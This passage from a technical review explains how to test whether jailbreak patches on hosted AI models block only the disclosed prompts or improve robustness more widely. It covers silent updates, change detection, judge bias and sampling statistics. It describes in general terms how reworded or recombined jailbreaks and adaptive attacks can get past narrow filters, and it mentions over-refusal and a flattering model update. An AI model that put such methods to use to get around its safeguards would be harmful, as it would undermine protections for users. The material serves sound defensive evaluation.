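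Filters outside a model can also determine its ranking. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark in four languages, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 because moderation in the companies' APIs blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. The other models scored between 0.17 and 0.89. Counting this moderation is reasonable because it protects customers of those services, but the scores don't measure how either model would respond to a prompt that got past the filter, or how much a prompt would have to change to get past it.

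### Results that nobody can reproduce or date

A published attack success rate is useful to later researchers only if they can tell which system it describes. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a security claim "bound" if a later reader can recover the system it was about, and "unbound" otherwise. Nobody can later check whether an unbound claim was correct when the researchers made it.

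One team might report that a prompt succeeds 80% of the time in May, and another might find that it succeeds 2% of the time in July. The first team may have made a mistake, the second may have used different settings or a different judge, or the developer may have changed the system in between. With a hosted AI model, unlike conventional software, the second team usually cannot install the version that the first team tested, so the disagreement may never be resolved.

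Researchers can't rely on a model's name to detect a change. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. Some names are meant to be reassigned to new releases, and Abraham and Bucknall traced one of them, "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Customers could follow those changes in DeepSeek's release notes, but a silent patch leaves no such record.

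An undated patch can also distort a test while it is running. If a tester spends two weeks on the 100 disclosed prompts of the worked example, and the patch arrives halfway through, the average success rate will be about 41%, a rate that no version of the system had. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends publishing records of individual attempts and failure rates for different numbers of tries. If those records included the time of each attempt, a reader could see the success rate drop partway through the test.

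### The missing "before" score

The variants' success rate before the patch is the easiest to lose of the four numbers needed to calculate the generalization gap. The jailbreak's author has usually measured the disclosed prompt before the patch, and anyone can measure both the prompt and the variants afterward. But once the developer has changed a hosted model, nobody outside the company can run the variants on the old system.

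In the worked example, we could conclude that the patch was narrow even without this number. The variants still succeed 70% of the time after the patch. If the patch did not make them more effective, their earlier rate was between 70% and 100%, so the gap is between 48 and 78 points.

The loss matters much more when the variants do badly after the patch. If they succeed only 10% of the time, their earlier rate could have been anything from 10% to 100%, and the gap anything from −12 to 78 points. The patch may have stopped the variants, which would make it a good patch, or the variants may never have worked well.

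Researchers must therefore test the variants before the developer changes anything, and with a silent patch nobody outside the developer knows when that will be. The safest time is before anyone publishes the jailbreak or reports it to the developer. Open models are an exception, because anyone who has kept the old weights can run the test later.

### A fall that needs no patch

Published jailbreaks can stop working even if the developer has done nothing. Suppose that 1,000 prompts each succeed 30% of the time. A researcher tries each prompt once and publishes only the 300 that succeed. Anyone who retests those 300 will find about 90 successes, because each prompt still succeeds 30% of the time. The list's success rate seems to have dropped from 100% to 30%, although the model hasn't changed.

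A larger sample does not remove this effect, because the researcher used the same result both to choose the prompts and to measure how well they worked. By chance, the number of successes on the retest would vary between roughly 74 and 106, so the fall would easily be statistically significant.

The fall is smaller if some prompts really are better than others. If p is the average success rate of all the prompts tried and v is the variance of their individual success rates, the expected rate on a retest of those that succeeded once is

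p + v/p.

In the first example, every prompt is equally likely to succeed, so v is zero and the retest gives 30%. If instead half of the 1,000 prompts succeed 50% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, the average is still 30%. But the retest gives about 43%, because the better prompts account for 250 of the 300 on the published list.

Real jailbreaks probably fall between these extremes. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten separate answers to each prompt. Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest. A researcher who tried one of those prompts only once could easily have recorded either a complete success or a complete failure.

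Selection can produce a large generalization gap even without a patch. In the example with equally good prompts, the disclosed prompts fall from 100% to 30%, while unselected variants stay at 30%. The gap is 70 points, the same as in the patched benchmark. A tester can avoid this by choosing the prompts, running them again while the system is still unpatched, and using only the second result as the "before" score. That score would be about 30%, and the gap would disappear.

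### Rerunning fixed prompts on a schedule

The simplest way for outsiders to notice an unannounced change is to send the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, which does this every two weeks. It prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and records which pages they refuse.

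The system found several changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while the newer GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion that it had previously repeated, and GPT-4.1 also refused more pages on the subject.

To check whether chance could explain the second change, Dai and colleagues ran several of the pages another 100 times on GPT-4.1. It explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12 times. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had passed the scheduled test, and it never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. The repeats show that one run per page can miss a frequent refusal. They are weaker evidence of when the behaviour changed, because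 the researchers had no earlier set of 100 runs for comparison. The researchers concluded that refusals had probably increased. They noted that Texas was passing a law on abortion medication at the time, but could only speculate about a connection.

Reusing the same prompts simplifies the statistics, because the tester can ignore every prompt whose result stayed the same. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares three successive versions of Claude Opus on 141 identical biology prompts, with five tries each. It found that 23 prompts changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way. If each change had been equally likely in either direction, all 23 would go the same way about once in four million times, so chance is a poor explanation. But the comparison doesn't establish whether Anthropic altered the model's training or something around it. The change also wasn't a clear gain in safety,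 since 21 of the 23 prompts were benign and the later version refused no additional harmful requests.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing AI systems in use, proposes comparing two versions by the share of a fixed set of requests for which the type of outcome differs, for example when one version answers a request and the next refuses it. This share counts changes in either direction, so it identifies requests that need a closer look but does not measure safety. It also misses changes within a type of outcome. If a patched model gives a vague, harmless reply where it used to give dangerous instructions, both replies count as answers and the change is not counted. The framework therefore adds a separate check of what the answers contain, and it supplements the fixed set with fresh requests at every update.

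For jailbreak patches, which prompts are affected can be more informative than how many. In the worked example, every change is among the 100 disclosed prompts and none is among the other 300. This would be good evidence of a prompt-specific patch, though the tester could not tell whether the developer had added a blocklist or retrained a classifier. The method can only find changes that affect the prompts on its list, and the developer receives those prompts whenever the tester sends them.

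### Comparing samples of answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so comparing one old answer with one new answer gives little evidence of whether the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares samples of answers instead. The tester collects several answers to each of about 25 prompts from a reference system and the same number from the service under test. The reference can be a copy of an open model or the same service at an earlier date.

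The next step is to measure how similar the answers are. The version that worked best counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, the unit of text that a model writes one at a time. If the system has not changed, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as two old answers resemble each other. The test combines three averages:

distance = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new),

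where S is the average similarity between pairs of answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that two old answers match at 12 positions on average and two new answers also match at 12. If an old and a new answer match at 12 positions as well, the distance is zero. If they match at only 9, it is 6. To find out whether a distance of 6 could be chance, the tester can shuffle the old and new answers together many times, split them at random and see how often the split produces a distance at least as large.

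Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for instance by storing the weights at lower precision or adding a hidden watermark to the text. With about ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median chance of detecting a change was 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Each test cost less than a dollar.

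Because the test detects any sufficiently large difference in a model's answers, it cannot identify the cause. Lower precision, a watermark and further training can all increase the distance it measures between answers. When the researchers trained a Llama model further on computer code, the test could detect the change from the model's answers to prompts about Wikipedia articles. An alarm after a jailbreak becomes public could therefore come from a safety patch or from an unrelated update in the same week.

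A result of "no difference" is just as limited. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of services that resell access to well-known models, used the same test and warned that a pass applies only to the prompts in the sample. A test with Wikipedia prompts would miss a filter that blocks one jailbreak, because the filter does not change the answers to those prompts. To detect it, the tester would have to include the jailbreak or something close to it. *From Models to Services* points out that outsiders have no reference weights for closed models and can only compare a service with its own past answers, which somebody must have collected before the change.

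### Tracking token probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some services return the highest of these probabilities with the answer, and these probabilities can reveal changes to the model that are too small to affect the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" every hour and ask for one token in return. The probabilities vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the server processes other customers' requests at the same time. The researchers therefore compare averages over 24 requests and report a change only if the difference is far outside its usual range.

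In laboratory tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, versus $146 for the test that compares samples of answers. The main obstacle is access, since only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs.

Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 services from 10 providers and found 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record of changes to check against, so they asked some of the providers. Two did not reply. Two others said they could not share details, and one of them added that it made changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and at least one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service converted tokens into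 text.

The method is also poorly suited to finding jailbreak patches outside the model. Retraining the model or rewriting its system prompt would probably shift the probabilities after "x", but adding a rule to a separate input classifier would not, as long as the classifier still lets "x" through. The researchers found no changes in 19 OpenAI services, which is good evidence that those models stayed the same but doesn't show whether the filters around them changed.

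A newer method needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for short prompts that make two tokens almost equally likely to begin the answer. They set the service to always choose the most probable token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time, but these prompts sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. This makes the method about as sensitive as tracking probabilities, and it costs roughly a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text.

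The researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case they could name the cause, because the provider, Together AI, had announced in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The method itself showed only that something had changed, and a silent patch has no changelog entry to explain the change.

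### Snapshots with changing filters

Many developers offer snapshots, dated versions of a model that are meant to stay unchanged. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined give their models dated or otherwise versioned names, and testers often rely on these to make results repeatable. A snapshot normally fixes the model's weights, but the developer can still change the system prompt, classifiers and monitoring around them. A jailbreak that worked on a snapshot in May might fail on the same snapshot in July because a new filter blocks it.

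The same snapshot can also have different filters on different platforms. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, runs OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply. A tester who runs a prompt through OpenAI in May and through Azure in July could mistake the extra filter for a patch.

Ristea and Mavroudis examined how stable OpenAI's snapshots are, using a code that OpenAI attaches to some answers to identify the configuration that produced them. They sent identical requests to six model names between March and May 2026 and collected 69,600 codes. The most stable snapshot returned 37 different codes, and the most common accounted for only 18.8% of its answers. GPT-4o's snapshot of 6 August 2024 returned 129 different codes.

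These figures show that the code cannot be used to prove a system is unchanged, but they do not show that the model's behaviour changed 129 times. OpenAI has not explained exactly what the code covers, and different hardware or server software could alter it. Much of the variation may be routine, since the probability tracking described above found no change in the same August 2024 snapshot between June and December 2025. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tracking and the code figures cover periods that do not overlap. The code would still be of little use for finding a patch, because it changes constantly with or without one, and OpenAI has now marked it as deprecated.

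### Requests that go to another model

A service may also send a request to a different model from the one the customer asked for, sometimes as a safety measure. For example, blocked Fable 5 requests go to an older model, and users are told, so a tester can separate those answers from Fable 5's own. Without a notice, the tester would record the older model's refusal as evidence about the newer one. None of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study disclosed in its API responses how it had routed a request.

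Rerouting can also be accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes ways for companies to manage updates to the AI services they rely on, cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time on the intended model but never on another model that receives 16% of the requests by mistake. Its measured success rate would fall from 50% to 42% without any patch, then recover when the provider fixed the routing.

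Some tests can identify a substitute model if it is one they already cover. LLMmap, for example, can tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy by sending a service eight chosen questions. It works well when a provider swaps one known model for another on every request, but it is much less useful when the service reroutes only requests that a classifier flags as dangerous, because LLMmap's questions are harmless and go to the usual model. To catch selective rerouting, a tester would have to examine the answers to the jailbreak prompts themselves, and many of those answers are short refusals that reveal little about which model wrote them.

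## Tests that tell a blocked prompt from wider robustness

To find out how broad a patch is, a tester has to run the disclosed prompt along with other prompts that a narrow patch and a broad one would affect differently.

### A before-and-after protocol

1. Fix the harmful requests, the judge, the number of attempts per prompt and the settings, including the system prompt and the type of account.
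2. Prepare four groups of prompts: the disclosed prompts, held-out variants of them, jailbreaks that use unrelated techniques, and harmless controls. The controls are harmless questions, asked once plainly and once inside the disclosed jailbreak.
3. Run every group before the patch, and save each answer with its time.
4. Run every group again after the patch with the same settings.
5. Mix the old and new answers and have the judge score them together, without dates.
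6. Report the counts for each group separately.

The table uses invented figures to show what four different changes would look like. The first three rows give attack success rates, and the last two give the share of harmless questions the system answered.

| Group | Before | Wording blocked | Technique blocked | Wider robustness | General over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed prompts | 80% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
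| Held-out variants | 78% | 70% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Unrelated techniques | 40% | 40% | 38% | 8% | 2% |
| Harmless questions inside the disclosed jailbreak | 95% | 4% | 4% | 93% | 10% |
| Harmless questions asked plainly | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 35% |

An average over all the groups would hide these differences. Real results will be less tidy, and several of the patterns have more than one possible cause.

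### Rewording the disclosed prompt

Someone outside the developer should write the held-out variants, using the same harmful requests as the disclosed prompts. It helps to include both light edits and complete rewrites. If changing a few words restores the jailbreak, the developer has probably blocked only the disclosed wording. If only complete rewrites work, the patch covers more than that wording but not the whole technique.

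A large generalization gap suggests memorization: the system now stops those particular prompts but has not become better at refusing the underlying requests. The developer may have put the prompts on a blocklist or trained a model too narrowly on them. The same pattern can arise without any patch if the researcher published only the prompts that happened to work on the first try. It can also arise if the published prompts depended on a quirk of the old model, for example because someone had adjusted them word by word until they worked. Any unrelated update could then break them without affecting more natural rewordings.

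Choosing at random which prompts to disclose would rule out both of these explanations. Suppose a researcher has 40 working prompts that use one technique, picks 20 at random to report and keeps the other 20 back. After the next update, 19 of the reported prompts and 4 of the unreported ones have stopped working. If reporting made no difference, a random split would put at least 19 of the 23 failures among the reported prompts about once in 900,000 times. This test makes the developer wait for half of the evidence, so the researcher should hand over the rest as soon as it is finished.

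### Putting a harmless question inside the jailbreak

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls a jailbreak's reusable wrapper the exploit and the harmful request inside it the payload. A tester can keep the exploit and replace the payload with a harmless question, such as how to bake bread. If the system answered this combined prompt before the patch and refuses it afterward, but still answers the question without the exploit, the patch responds to the exploit.

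The tester can then put the harmless bread question in a reworded wrapper. If the model also refuses this version, that suggests the developer has blocked more than the original wording. This control is convenient because nobody has to obtain or judge a dangerous answer, although using the wrapper may still count against the tester's account.

An answer to the bread question is harder to interpret. The system may have learned to assess the request separately from its wrapper, which would be a real improvement. But the bread question would also get through if the blocklist entry contained the whole original prompt, including the payload. Running other harmful requests in the same wrapper distinguishes these cases, because a system that assesses requests separately should refuse them, while the blocklist entry would let them through.

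Whether a refusal of the bread question is a fault depends on the wrapper. The defence in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025) includes instructions to identify what the user is really asking and not to treat a query as harmful solely because it uses the same strategy as known attacks. By that standard, the refusal is a mistake. A developer might reasonably accept it for a wrapper that has no ordinary use, but it is a bigger problem if the wrapper resembles a request for fiction or translation, which many people make.

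Testers also need a rule for scoring partial answers. The annotation manual in *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, allows only the labels "refuse" and "answer". A reply that gives useful help counts as an answer even if it includes warnings, and a polite reply with no useful content counts as a refusal.

The choice of harmless questions matters too. *Membrane* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, used harmless prompts written for the study, so it also tested two sets written by other people, both designed to look superficially like harmful requests. Two of the filters it compared, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, had low false-refusal rates on one set but refused about three quarters of the other, so testing only on the first set would have missed most of the problem.

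### Unrelated and recombined techniques

If a patch lowers the success rate of techniques unrelated to the disclosed one, its effect is probably general. The harmless controls then show whether the model has become better at recognising harmful requests or just refuses more of everything.

New combinations of known techniques provide an intermediate test. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination falls outside the model's safety training. If a developer patches each reported technique separately, its model could therefore pass a test of every technique on the list and still fail on pairs of them.

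Some training carries over to new combinations of jailbreak methods. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a small open model on elements of two or three jailbreak methods from a set of five. The model became more resistant to combinations it had not seen, but how much it improved depended on which methods had supplied the examples. A good result on one combination is therefore weak evidence about the others, so a tester should sample many.

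Combining jailbreak techniques can also garble the request until the model no longer understands it. If a combination fails after the patch, that failure is therefore evidence of the patch's effect only if the same combination worked before the patch.

### Prompts that appeared after the patch

Prompts written after the patch are automatically held out, even if nobody keeps them secret, because the developer cannot have trained on prompts that did not exist yet.

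Piet and colleagues used dates in this way to test jailbreak detectors. They collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They then retrained the detector every week, using its own earlier classifications as labels instead of new human ones. Weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, with the false-alarm rate fixed at one in a thousand harmless prompts.

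That is an impressive result for a method that uses so few resources, but the data probably made detection easier. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from only 76 wrappers, which the researchers sampled according to votes on a jailbreak-sharing website and filled with different harmful requests. Many of the same wrappers therefore appeared repeatedly in the detector's inputs. The researchers also assume that attackers do not know about the detector or adjust to it.

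Even the retrained detector did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of attack. When researchers tried two types of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the data, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other, counting only those that produced harmful answers. A second method separates a suspicious prompt into wrapper and payload, tries the wrapper with ten other harmful requests, and checks how many kinds of harm appear in the answers. It caught 51% and 79%. New wording matters less to this method because it tests what a wrapper does instead of how it reads. However, the second method was less accurate than the detector on familiar jailbreaks.

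Newer prompts may differ from older ones in more than age. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of models that read images, addressed one such difference. It fixed its defence on 31 May 2026 and added four attacks on 16 July. All four used images, whereas most of the seven earlier attacks used text, so the images could have caused a difference in results between the groups. The study therefore also compared the four with the two earlier image attacks. For eight of ten filter-model pairs in each image group, the defence's measured advantage remained statistically significant after correction. The four added attacks were new to this defence, but they came from already published research.

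People who write jailbreak prompts after a patch may be responding to it, and they tend to share only what works. A high success rate among these later prompts therefore shows that the system is still vulnerable, but it doesn't measure how much the patch helped.

### Private test sets

A tester can also write new prompts and keep them private, but it is hard to make them comparable to the public ones. Young compared safety classifiers on public prompts and only 145 new ones, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That margin is too small to explain one classifier's 57-point fall, but the business and research framing of many new prompts still could. The comparison would have been much more informative if the new prompts had used the same styles in the same proportions as the public set.

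A private set also becomes less private each time the tester sends it to a hosted service. The tester can limit this by dividing the set into batches and retiring each batch after one before-and-after comparison.

### Variant Sensitivity Measure and Union Coverage

Testing a technique in many versions produces many success rates, and the highest of them can mislead. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best version with the average one:

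VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate.

It is 0 if all versions work equally well and close to 1 if one version works far better than the rest. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of harmful requests on which at least one version succeeds:

UC = number of requests that any tested version gets answered / number of requests tested.

Suppose a technique has four versions, and a tester tries each on ten requests. The developer then blocks version A, the only one published.

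| Version | Requests on which it works | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (disclosed) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% | 0% |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% | 40% |
| C | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 40% | 40% |
| D | 8, 9 | 20% | 20% |

Before the patch, the best rate is 60% and the mean is 40%, so VSM is (60 − 40) / 60, or 0.33. At least one version works on nine of the ten requests, so UC is 90%. The patch cuts the disclosed prompt's rate from 60% to zero. The best rate is then 40% and the mean is 25%, so VSM rises to 0.375. UC stays at 90% because B, C and D together cover the same nine requests, so an attacker who tries all four versions still succeeds on as many requests as before.

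UC is more useful than VSM for judging a patch. VSM would not change if a patch halved the success rate of every version, and a tester can raise it by adding versions that never work. VSM is worth reporting after a patch, though, because a high value can mean that one version still works after the patch stopped the others.

Maple and colleagues calculated both figures for two attacks on small open models, using 100 harmful requests. They tested nine configurations of an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's answers, and 36 of an attack that hides the request in a code.

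| Attack and target | Best rate | Mean rate | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Rewriting, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Code, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Code, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Code, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

They warn that if a defender patches only the reported configuration, many requests may still succeed with the others. The clearest example is Llama, where the strongest configuration worked on 17 requests and at least one of the 36 worked on 43.

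Some of that increase may come from trying 36 times rather than from differences between the configurations. If each configuration had succeeded on a random selection of requests at its own measured rate, the 36 together would have covered about 64 of the 100. The observed 43 is lower, probably because some requests are easier than others. To separate the two effects, a tester can run the best configuration 36 times and compare its coverage with the combined coverage of 36 different configurations.

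### Giving edited copies to many testers

Good safeguards make a patching process hard to test, because testers find few jailbreaks to patch. If they find only one in a month, the developer can observe only one patch. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to get more evidence from each discovery. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level, and this one concerns a hypothetical developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours.

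When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it to make N variations and gives one to each of N testers, who continue as if they had found it themselves. The developer already records how many harmful requests each tester gets answered over time, so it now has N records of what happens after a jailbreak becomes available, instead of one.

Ordinary testing would also misrepresent the speed of patching. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of harmful requests before the next daily update, whereas a real attacker might use only a few answers a day. In the example, the developer therefore runs its patching process after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

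The safety case also bars the developer from training on the testers' prompts except through this patching process. Otherwise the safeguards could become good at stopping these testers and no one else. The testers receive large payments for success and should have no shares in the company.

This test is a proposal and was not tried out. The N copies all derive from one jailbreak, so they show only how the process handles that jailbreak. The developer also writes the edits, so it could prepare for them. If an outside group wrote them instead, the test would measure the patch's reach as well as its speed.

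### Attackers who respond to the patch

All the prompts so far could be written in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the prompt in response to the defence. Timm and colleagues classify an attack as adaptive if the attacker uses the target's responses. Repeatedly querying the target and adjusting the prompt is therefore adaptive, but having a language model rewrite a prompt once, without seeing any answers, is still a fixed test. They left adaptive attacks out of the first version of their standard because these are often more complex and expensive.

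Leaving out adaptive attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Young's review of earlier research cites simple adaptive attacks that succeeded almost every time against leading models. In Maple and colleagues' experiment on Mistral, the best version of a rewriting attack worked on 24% of requests after one round of revision and 69% after three. A tester who stopped after the first round would have concluded that the model resisted about three quarters of the requests.

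Adaptive attacks are the best test of whether a patch would hold up against a determined person, but their results are hard to compare before and after a patch because they depend on the attacker's skill and time. If the same team attacks both times, it will have learned from the first round and may do better in the second even if the patch is good. Using two comparable teams with the same time limit reduces this problem, as does reporting how long each team took to get its first harmful answer.

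### Changes in the test that look like a patch

Repeating a test with a different judge, a different number of attempts or different text before the jailbreak can make the jailbreak look patched when it isn't, or hide a real patch.

**The judge.** Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate that an imperfect judge will report on average. If α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

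measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but it reports 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. This happens if the judge's TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% for the first system but 76% and 16% for the second. If the two systems were the same model before and after an update that changed only its writing style, the update would look like a patch that lowered the rate by 14 percentage points.

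A tester can correct for this by having people label a sample of answers from each system and each group of prompts. Those labels give estimates of TPR and FPR, and rearranging the formula gives

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For both systems in the example, the corrected rate is 50%.

The same judge can be strict about one attack and lenient about another, so choosing a stricter judge does not solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues scored an attack based on fictional scenarios across 150 combinations of model and request. A trained classifier found no successes, while a language model with written scoring rules found 56. For attacks that use less common languages, the classifier found 94 successes and the language model found 4.

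**The number of attempts.** In the same study, the researchers tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna. When they gave the fiction attack one answer per request and the rewriting attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each, the fiction attack succeeded on 32% of requests and the rewriting attack on 64%. When they gave the fiction attack five answers and the rewriting attack one search, the rates were 66% and 16%. Anyone who saw only the two rates for the rewriting attack might conclude that a developer had patched it, although the model was the same throughout.

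Chouldechova and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison on similar grounds. It reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but the first figure came from choosing the best of 392 answers per request and the second from a single answer. They recommend that any attack using many attempts should have to beat the plain request repeated as many times. On Llama 2, repeating plain requests 50 times at a high randomness setting produced at least one success for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had reached 88%, under a slightly different judge. When testing a patch, this baseline shows how much of the remaining success rate is due to the jailbreak rather than to repetition.

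A test can keep the model and the jailbreak fixed and change the context that precedes the jailbreak. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changed only the system prompt, using five ordinary personality descriptions that did not mention safety, and tested seven open models with three attacks. In 18 of the 21 model-attack combinations, at least one description made the jailbreak more successful than the default setting did. The largest increase in success rate was from 2% to 58%, on Llama 2 7B. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of a different attack fell from 54% to 2%.

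Everyday instructions had similar effects. One model had a default rate of 14%. Telling it to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 percentage points, and telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered it by 10. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so chance variation in the answers cannot explain these changes.

These were mostly older and fairly small models, so the effect on current commercial systems could be quite different. But a drop from 54% to 2% is as large as many successful patches would produce. A tester who used an API with no system prompt in May and a chat application with hidden instructions in July could easily mistake the difference for a patch. A new system prompt could also hide a real patch by raising the success rate while the patch lowers it. Running the whole protocol under several fixed system prompts makes both mistakes less likely, if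 the tester can control the prompt.

### What small samples can show

Testers often report that a patched jailbreak never succeeded in their trials. If each of n independent trials has probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

If none of 20 trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With no successes in 100 trials, that upper limit falls to about 3%, and with none in 1,000 it falls to about 0.3%.

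Low success rates still matter if an attacker can keep trying. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. At the 3% bound, that chance is 95%. A tester who sees no successes in 100 trials therefore cannot rule out that an attacker who makes another 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which they often are not. Suppose a jailbreak always works on one request out of 100 and never on the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at each request will still succeed on only 1% of the requests, not 63%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. When they raised the randomness of Llama 2's answers, the success rate for a single answer mostly stayed near 20%, but the share of requests with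 at least one success in 49 answers rose. The added randomness gave more requests a small chance of success.

Ten variants tried ten times each give 100 trials, but only ten independent observations if each variant either always works or never does. If every trial fails, the upper bound on the share of variants that work is 26%, rather than the 3% that 100 independent observations would give. Testers who want to know how far a patch reaches usually learn more by adding variants than by repeating them.

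Attempts can influence one another. Later attempts become less likely to succeed if the service restricts an account after several suspicious prompts, and more likely to succeed if the attacker learns from each refusal. Repeating a prompt adds no information when the settings always produce the same answer.

### Why finite tests are still useful

No finite number of tests can prove that a model is robust. Even for the two models on which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations, up to 0.3% of all valid combinations (about 300,000) could still be universal jailbreaks under the 3/n rule. Random sampling also understates what a skilled attacker can do, since combinations chosen by experts succeeded far more often against the weaker models.

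The objection rules out claims of complete robustness, but most claims about patches are more modest, and tests can refute them. If a developer announces that it has blocked a technique, a few working variants are enough to disprove this. Timm and colleagues describe their own standard in a similar way. They say that a model that fails it lacks defences other companies already use, though a model that passes is not guaranteed to be secure.

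A test that finds no jailbreak can still help estimate what further attempts would cost. For the two models in which they found no universal jailbreak, the researchers estimated the minimum that someone using their method would probably have to spend to find one. The estimate doesn't cover attackers with better methods, but developers and outsiders can compare estimates from before and after a patch.

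## Evidence from deployed models, 2023 to 2026

Outside researchers have rarely been able to test a patch whose date and target they knew, so they have mostly compared successive versions of models. A few of these comparisons follow enough of the before-and-after protocol to suggest whether old jailbreaks stopped working because of narrow patches or because the models had become harder to jailbreak in general.

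### The same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues, who found signs of an undisclosed safeguard in ChatGPT in 2023, ran the same jailbreak prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They used 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups of similar jailbreaks and 129 from smaller groups. They asked forbidden questions from 13 areas, ranging from malware to financial advice, both inside each jailbreak prompt and without one. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question, not if it merely described the topic.

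| Version | Plain questions | 55 common prompts, average | Best common prompt | 129 rarer prompts, average | Best rarer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June 2023 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November 2023 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

Something that changed between June and November must have caused most of the drop. Selection is a poor explanation because prompts chosen for their early successes tend to do worse on any retest, so it would already have lowered the rates in the June retest, when they barely moved.

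Whatever changed between March and November did not make GPT-3.5 refuse more forbidden questions in general, because the model answered as many plain questions (those asked without a jailbreak) in November as in March. It answered plain questions four times as often as questions inside common jailbreaks. The plain rate is high because the list of forbidden questions includes requests for legal and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 often gave. It answered only 5.3% of plain questions about illegal activity.

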